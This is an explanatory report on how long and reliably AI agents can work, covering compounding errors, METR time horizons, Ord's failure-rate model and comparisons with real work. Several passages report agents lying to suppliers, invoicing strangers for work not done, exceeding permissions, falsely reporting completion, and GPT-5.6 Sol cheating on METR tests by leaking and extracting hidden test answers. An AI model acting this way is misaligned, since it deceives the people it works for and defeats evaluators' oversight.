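| Alloy study (Fei and colleagues) | About two weeks | Simulate copper–zinc surfaces | Objective, then 15 interventions | Completed study |
| 15 businesses (Andon Labs) | 77 hours | Invent and run businesses | Money, accounts and rules | All lost money |

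### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to ask how many steps an agent can complete at a required success rate. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* the required success rate, the length is

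*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At 99.9% per-step accuracy, an agent has an even chance of completing about 693 steps in a row without an error. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of completing about 6,931. This improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point is hard to detect on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that every uncaught error ruins the task. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to recover and that the check never damages good work. Real runs violate all of these assumptions, which can make success more or less likely than calculated. If errors cause further errors and the average rate doubles to 0.2%, the chance of success without a check falls from 37% to about 14%. But errors may also be concentrated in some of the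 runs. If half the runs have no errors and the other half have a rate of 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but about 57% of runs succeed.

The assumption about the check matters most. An evaluator built on the same model as the generator may misinterpret the task in the same way. If half of all errors are undetectable to the evaluator and it catches nine in ten of the rest, the chance of success falls from 90% to about 58%. Tests that measure the outcome directly, such as whether a compiled program runs, are less prone to this problem.

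### Controlled studies of long execution

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Since the plan and the knowledge are provided by the words and the dictionary, the model only has to keep repeating these steps.

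All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But with one word per turn and no written reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run continued. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With no errors in the history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In other models, removing the earlier answers reduced the effect,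 which is another reason to reset an agent's context.

The researchers then measured how many additions a reasoning model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain an eighteenfold difference in the number of additions completed.

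Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how errors accumulate. The task also leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. It has one correct path, and the scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tests agents on families of more realistic tasks with increasing numbers of steps. It also finds that small errors compound until agents fail almost systematically, but differences between domains make it hard to identify a single length at which agents break down.

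Andon Labs' simulated vending business tests whether an agent can stay coherent through a very long series of easy decisions. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The original study, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), reported that a run used more than 20 million tokens and that every model had some runs that went off course. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

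Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent starts with $500 and tools for notes and reminders, and has a simulated year to make money. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, a clear improvement over the models of early 2025.

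OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from September 2026. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. A run cost about $104 with Sol and $810 with Astra, so Sol achieved almost the same result for about an eighth of the price.

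Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Lost coherence can't explain the whole gap, because the score also depends on skill in finding suppliers and negotiating with them. A simulated year also doesn't demonstrate a year of autonomy, since the software can skip the nights and each decision is simple. The test shows that current agents can do a routine job coherently over thousands of messages, but not that they could manage a difficult project for as long.

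### Signs of failure in a log

When an agent loses track of its goal, its recent plans no longer match its original instructions. It may drop a requirement, spend hours on a side issue or start to wrap up with much of the work undone. A judge can detect this by comparing those instructions with the objective the agent states at several points in the run.

Loops are easier to see, because the same action recurs and nothing else changes. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of progress. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* (2026), an agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours to promote a phone app. It made some legitimate improvements to the code, but spent most of the day searching for a sales channel and earned nothing. In another run, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns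 that it was still waiting for a reply.

An early mistake can be harder to trace, because the visible failure comes much later. In the 95 failed runs, the first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in most of those runs, no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. A judge should therefore read backwards from a failure to the first false statement and check whether later steps relied on it.

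These percentages rest on a Claude model's classification of the failures. A comparison with human labels supported many of the early origins it assigned, and in 37 of 88 runs the model placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive. The study includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents make an early mistake and recover. Most runs had a few dozen steps or fewer, and a run of several days gives an agent more time both to find an error and to build on it.

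An agent games its success measure when the number improves but the user gets nothing of value. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including some that followed a task's literal wording but defeated its purpose. In Bottleneck Labs' test, one agent sought revenue by invoicing strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. In the vending simulation, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra scored highest without lying. A judge who looks only at the final balance would miss this difference. Agents also sometimes exceed the permissions users give them, so the judge should compare the logged actions with those permissions.

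A false report of completion is a claim in the log that no successful test supports. The agent may mark a feature as finished after checking only that its button appears. Sometimes the scaffold causes the false report. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who read only the answer would have mistaken this software fault for a failure of the model's reasoning.

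A log with none of these signs can still record poor judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

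## Measuring the longest tasks AI systems can finish

The log of one run can show where an agent went wrong, but measuring how its chance of success changes as tasks get longer requires running it on many tasks of known length. METR has done this for many leading models since 2025, and forecasters rely heavily on the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

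The models of early 2025 did very well in examinations but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. In a 2025 summary of its method, METR proposed that agents struggle to string many actions together more often than they lack the skill for any single action. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent can do it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person seconds, and the longest take a skilled professional a day or more. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can score nearly all the results.

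METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. One slow worker therefore affects the result less. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

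The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR first chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small practice set. It then runs the agent six independent times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a fault in the test, and METR rescores those runs where necessary. If the agent succeeds in all six runs of one task, METR can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that task is at least about 61%. METR gets a more precise estimate by combining the results of all the tasks.

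It does this by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)]).

The logarithms give the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of the task's length. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and that chance is 50%.

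Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·²), or about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance is about 23%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, which here is 16 hours divided by about five, or 3.2 hours.

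A flatter curve with the same 50% horizon would mean a shorter 80% horizon but a better chance of finishing tasks that take several days. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore suit different kinds of work.

METR estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. METR also plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the March 2025 data, an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

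### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR said models of that period almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took them more than about four hours.

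By January 2026, METR needed longer tasks, so *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved the tests to different software. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

Changing the tasks could shift a model's score considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 lost more than half of its horizon. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but comparisons between models should still use only one version of the suite. Changing the software mattered less, although two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better on the old system. METR thinks its scaffold on that system probably suited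 them better.

The next models came close to exhausting the new suite. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses. Results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra.

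In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An agent that passes nearly every task has too few failures for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

METR published a longer suite on November 20, 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

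The week-long horizon agrees with the earlier trend. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, the 131-day doubling time would have brought the leading model to 40 hours by about September. Cotra's January forecast was lower, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

| First estimate | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---|
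| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
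| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Longer suite |

The first four rows give the revised estimates from *Time Horizon 1.1*. For Amodei's autonomy criterion, the last row is evidence that the best models succeed about half the time on some well-specified tasks that take a person days. Amodei also mentions tasks that take weeks. Two working weeks is 80 hours, one doubling beyond a 40-hour horizon, so a model with that horizon would have about a 35% chance of success, given the slope assumed above.

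### Tasks that need judgment

The November report also covers work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged the designs. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments, and their ratings were worse than people's. METR's September 2026 summary describes two earlier tests it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before release: a similar set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

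According to news accounts of the design test, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard, because an evaluation can be competently designed without being worth running.

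The staff's verdict matters more to a judge than the ratings do, because an employee who spends a week on a design that nobody uses has not finished the job. The ratings are still evidence of quick improvement, but METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how long it will continue. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The way companies train their models may partly explain this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a good score, so the method works best where a computer can check answers quickly. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Many tasks in biology are hard to check, since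 it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth doing.

### Ord's constant failure rate

METR publishes 80% horizons but not the 99% horizons that would matter most for unattended work. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

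The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate them in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that any one failure ruins the task. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive material decays. If *H* is again the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

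*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail at a rate of about 1.7% per hour. The longest task it could finish with success rate *s* is its horizon *H* multiplied by log₂(1/*s*), which gives about 13 hours at 80% and about 35 minutes at 99%. Sinha and colleagues' formula uses the same mathematics to count steps instead of working time.

Ord's curve and METR's match at the 50% horizon but differ for shorter and longer tasks. The table compares them for a 40-hour horizon, again with an assumed slope of 0.6 for METR's curve.

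| Required success rate | Task length, Ord's model | Task length, logistic curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

For a 160-hour task, or four working weeks, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of success and the logistic curve gives 23%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for the multi-week tasks in Amodei's definition, where METR has the least data.

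Ord found that his model fitted METR's early data fairly well for a model with only one adjustable number. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15 minutes.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On the original suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. METR explained that Claude Opus 4.5 did unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattened its curve. Assuming a constant failure rate overestimates such a system's reliability on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones.

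GPT-5's results also count against the simplest version of the model, because about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon had the same outcome in all six runs. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. Much of the risk of failure must therefore come from the particular task rather than from chance during the run. Ord's model can account for this by giving each task its own failure rate, but then the average success rate no longer follows a single decay curve.

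People don't fit Ord's constant-failure-rate model well either. Their success falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts, and Ord suggests that they may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. An AI agent that learned to do the same would succeed at long tasks more often than the model predicts from its 50% horizon.

For now, the model gives good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as 40 hours of dependable work. It also gives a rough estimate of how long an agent would take to become dependable. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the leading AI system would go from 50% success on a 40-hour task to 80% in about six months and to 99% in about 22 months. The logistic curve with the assumed slope gives about eight months and 28 months.

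### Objections to the measurements

Critics object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR agrees. It made the tasks self-contained so that people and agents would start with the same information. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

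METR bases its human times on people who have never seen the project before, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same software for years would need less time, so the horizon overstates how much of that person's work the agent can replace. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that measurements of real work inside OpenAI and Google give far shorter horizons.

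A more technical objection is that most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that supposedly take eight hours or more. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates. Measuring these times would be expensive. If three people each attempted 30 tasks of 40 hours, the work would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, and some of the attempts would fail.

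ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human time for each task as uncertain rather than exact. The confidence intervals widened by 14%, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be about 17 hours or 92.

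METR counts only successful attempts, which introduces an error in the other direction. When three people fail at a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, recording two hours makes the task look easier than it was. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

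We can therefore trust the direction and approximate speed of the trend more than any single horizon. But a judge deciding whether a system can do a week's work needs to know that system's horizon.

Cheating can make it impossible to state a model's horizon even approximately. METR began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. According to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026), in one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

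新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the horizon at 11.3 hours if METR counts such runs as failures and 270 hours if it counts them as successes, with uncertainty ranging from 5 to 11,400 hours. METR did not offer a firm figure. It noted that the wording of the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

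When an agent steals the answer, neither way of counting the run establishes whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. But it broke the rules while unsupervised, and Amodei's comparison with a smart employee gives a judge good reason to fail it for that.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, we need a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Every benchmark's scores are related to ability, but a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

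The time horizon has proper units, because 40 hours of human work is twice as long as 20. But going from 20 hours to 40 may not take the same gain in ability as going from one hour to two. Under Ord's model, both changes mean halving the failure rate, and nobody knows whether that is harder at longer horizons. METR's finding that an exponential curve fits best is about how horizons grow over time, so it doesn't address Lewis's point.

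His objection is strongest against forecasts that treat the curve as a measure of intelligence. It mostly doesn't affect Amodei's criterion, which depends on whether a system can finish tasks of a certain length, not on how much ability each doubling represents.

### Horizons outside software

METR's horizon mainly describes software work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it applied a rougher version of the method to nine existing benchmarks, including tests of mathematics contest problems, scientific questions, the use of ordinary computer programs, simulated robots and self-driving cars. Few of the benchmarks had good data on how long the tasks take people, so METR had to estimate many of the task lengths.

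Horizons grew exponentially in most of these fields, but from very different starting points. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics and scientific questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. An agent that could complete an hour-long programming task might therefore fail at a few minutes' work in unfamiliar point-and-click software, and many laboratory instruments come with such software.

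The scientific questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A model can answer them all without planning or carrying out an experiment, so the result is evidence of knowledge and reasoning. None of the nine benchmarks took place in a wet laboratory.

Anyone extending the method to laboratory work would also have to decide what counts as a task's length, because METR's measure leaves out the time spent waiting for cells to grow. Six hours of cell care spread over ten days would count as a six-hour task, well within the best models' time horizon on software tasks.

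## Comparing test results with real work

METR gives an agent complete instructions and a clear goal. Assignments at work often have neither, and the person assigning the work may not know whether it can be done. Several organisations have measured how agents perform on work that somebody wanted done. The agents succeed much less often than METR's horizons suggest, though part of the difference comes from how each organisation defines success.

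### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement appeared in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the first of two reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, those agents were running 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

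The sample consists of requests that researchers made at work. OpenAI had an AI agent decide whether each request succeeded, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. That is acceptable for an intern, but Amodei's smart employee should need less help, unless most of the interventions were answers to reasonable questions.

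The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents succeeded without any intervention. The first two rows below give those estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are a rough conversion into time horizons.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
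|---|---:|---:|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The conversion treats each group as a single task at the geometric mean of its lower and upper limits, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points. Such a curve can fit any two points exactly, so the fit gives no margin of error, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated far below the range of the data. By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but apparently kept failing some short ones.

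OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate the improvement. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

These figures don't include a human comparison. The 46% result is poor if a colleague would have finished 90% of the same requests without coming back for help, but it is close to human performance if the colleague would have finished 55%.

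Researchers value the agents despite the failures. In a hypothetical survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a lot of time if someone notices the failures, but that is different from working alone for days.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam compares OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with the horizons that METR's trend would predict. At 80% success, when Naam matches the models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the ratios rise to 133 and 177. That second predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

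Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam also applies this argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The original version of *AI 2027* predicted horizons more than 110 times as long as those inside either company.

Naam's figure for OpenAI, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, is plausible because the success rates in the table give about 16 minutes. They also support Naam's point that this horizon has grown slowly.

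The prediction is the less reliable side of the comparison, because METR never measured a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam derives that figure by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, into a task length. The figure is also well above 16 hours, the longest horizon for which METR trusted its suite at the time.

The conversion also assumes that a model's overall score reflects its skill at software, which is what METR mainly tests. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The order reverses on software alone, where Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. An overall score can therefore predict too long a horizon for one model and too short a one for another.

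We can estimate how much of the gap comes from this extrapolation by using METR's November result instead. Astra's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours if the slope is 0.6, as assumed earlier. Using eight hours instead of 26.7 lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 40. With 16 minutes as the internal horizon, the ratio is about 30. Extrapolation therefore explains the largest ratios, but a gap of 30 to 40 times remains.

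Some of the remaining difference comes from how success is defined. A METR task includes everything the agent needs from the start. At work, a researcher may supply a missing detail halfway through, and OpenAI then doesn't count the task as unaided. If half of October's successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention, as in the September report, agents would have finished about 70% of those tasks with or without help. Counting both kinds of success would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to about 20, assuming the slope from the October data.

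This estimate is very rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. It suggests that the horizon inside OpenAI is probably between two and 20 hours under Amodei's criterion, which allows an agent to ask for clarification but not to have someone else do its thinking. OpenAI could narrow the range by reporting what the interventions contained.

Real work also includes assignments that nobody could complete. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or abandon a request because priorities have changed. Critics have raised this problem with Naam, and it affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, that shortens the 80% horizon from eight hours to 1.6, but the 50% horizon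 only to about 26 hours. If 20% are impossible, an agent has to complete all the others to reach 80%.

Differences in the human completion times could account for another large part of the gap. METR bases task lengths on people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are based on a researcher who already knows the code, the same work counts as a shorter task. If a newcomer needs three times as long, METR's horizon would be three times OpenAI's for identical performance. OpenAI's data also cover whatever models its researchers used, while METR tests one model at a time with a scaffold it has adjusted on practice tasks.

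These factors multiply. Impossible tasks could produce a fivefold difference in the 80% horizon and unfamiliar code a threefold one, for a combined difference of fifteenfold. Interventions or older models could double that to thirtyfold. So METR and the companies could both be measuring correctly. But the 15% and the factor of three are only illustrations, and neither OpenAI nor Google has published the data needed to replace them with real values.

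Naam is right that employers should not expect an agent left alone with an ordinary eight-hour assignment to succeed four times in five, whatever METR's curve implies, and this is the point that matters most to them. The evidence that capability is growing slowly is weaker, because the implied 50% horizon inside OpenAI more than doubled in seven months. Naam also acknowledges that the internal data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, and that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be further ahead.

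### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

Tests built from freelance projects avoid several of these problems because a professional has already completed every project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects 240 paid projects from 23 fields. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count the project as automated only if the agent's is at least as good, so an agent gets no credit for a nearly finished job.

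In October 2025 the best agent automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. The evaluators judged 45.6% of the failures to be below professional standard and another 35.7% to be incomplete or malformed. The early agents often failed to produce usable work at all, a more basic problem than lacking taste.

Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That would be about 99 of the full set of 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

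The improvement is strong evidence against the idea that AI progress is confined to tasks a computer can score. The results also show that a model's time horizon on one kind of work is a poor guide to its performance on others. METR measured Astra's time horizon at about a working week, yet the model failed at nearly four in five freelance projects. The index covers many fields besides software, and a project's difficulty depends on more than its length. A client who used Fable 5.2 would still have to reject or repair most of its work.

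Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judges the work by the standard it applies to its employees. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six leading models on five kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, satisfying an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists.

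The 65% score measures something different from the 41.3% on the freelance index. An agent could score 65% on every task without finishing any of them to an acceptable standard, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round. The models may also have satisfied the easier items, so 65% does not mean that they are about two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Someone still has to find out which items are wrong, and that may take as much expertise as doing the task.

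In the November round, Hong again graded by hand and found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a much larger gap than their roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would suggest.

Epoch drops tasks from its collection once AI can do them, so the collection will always contain tasks that AI cannot do. This makes failure on every task more likely than it sounds. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. The findings show that a large part of Epoch's work still needs people, but they do not show that this share is constant.

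| Measurement | Sample | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Researchers' requests of 4–8 hours | An AI classifier finds that the agent succeeded with no intervention | 35% |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | Paid freelance projects | Work at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% for Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Tasks from Epoch's own work | Every item in the employee standard | No model passed any task |

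### Research with no fixed answer

The tests described so far give agents work whose outcome somebody can at least describe in advance, but research often begins with a question and no agreed way to answer it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI that would match one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. Epoch scored each invention by how much of the human method's improvement it achieved.

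GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, without fully solving the task, but their training data included the human method. Nobody can tell how much of their advantage came from better research and how much from reproducing that method. A test of invention is therefore useful only for a short time, and anyone judging the results has to check what was public before the model finished training.

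Kirgis and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions assessed the results and rejected both.

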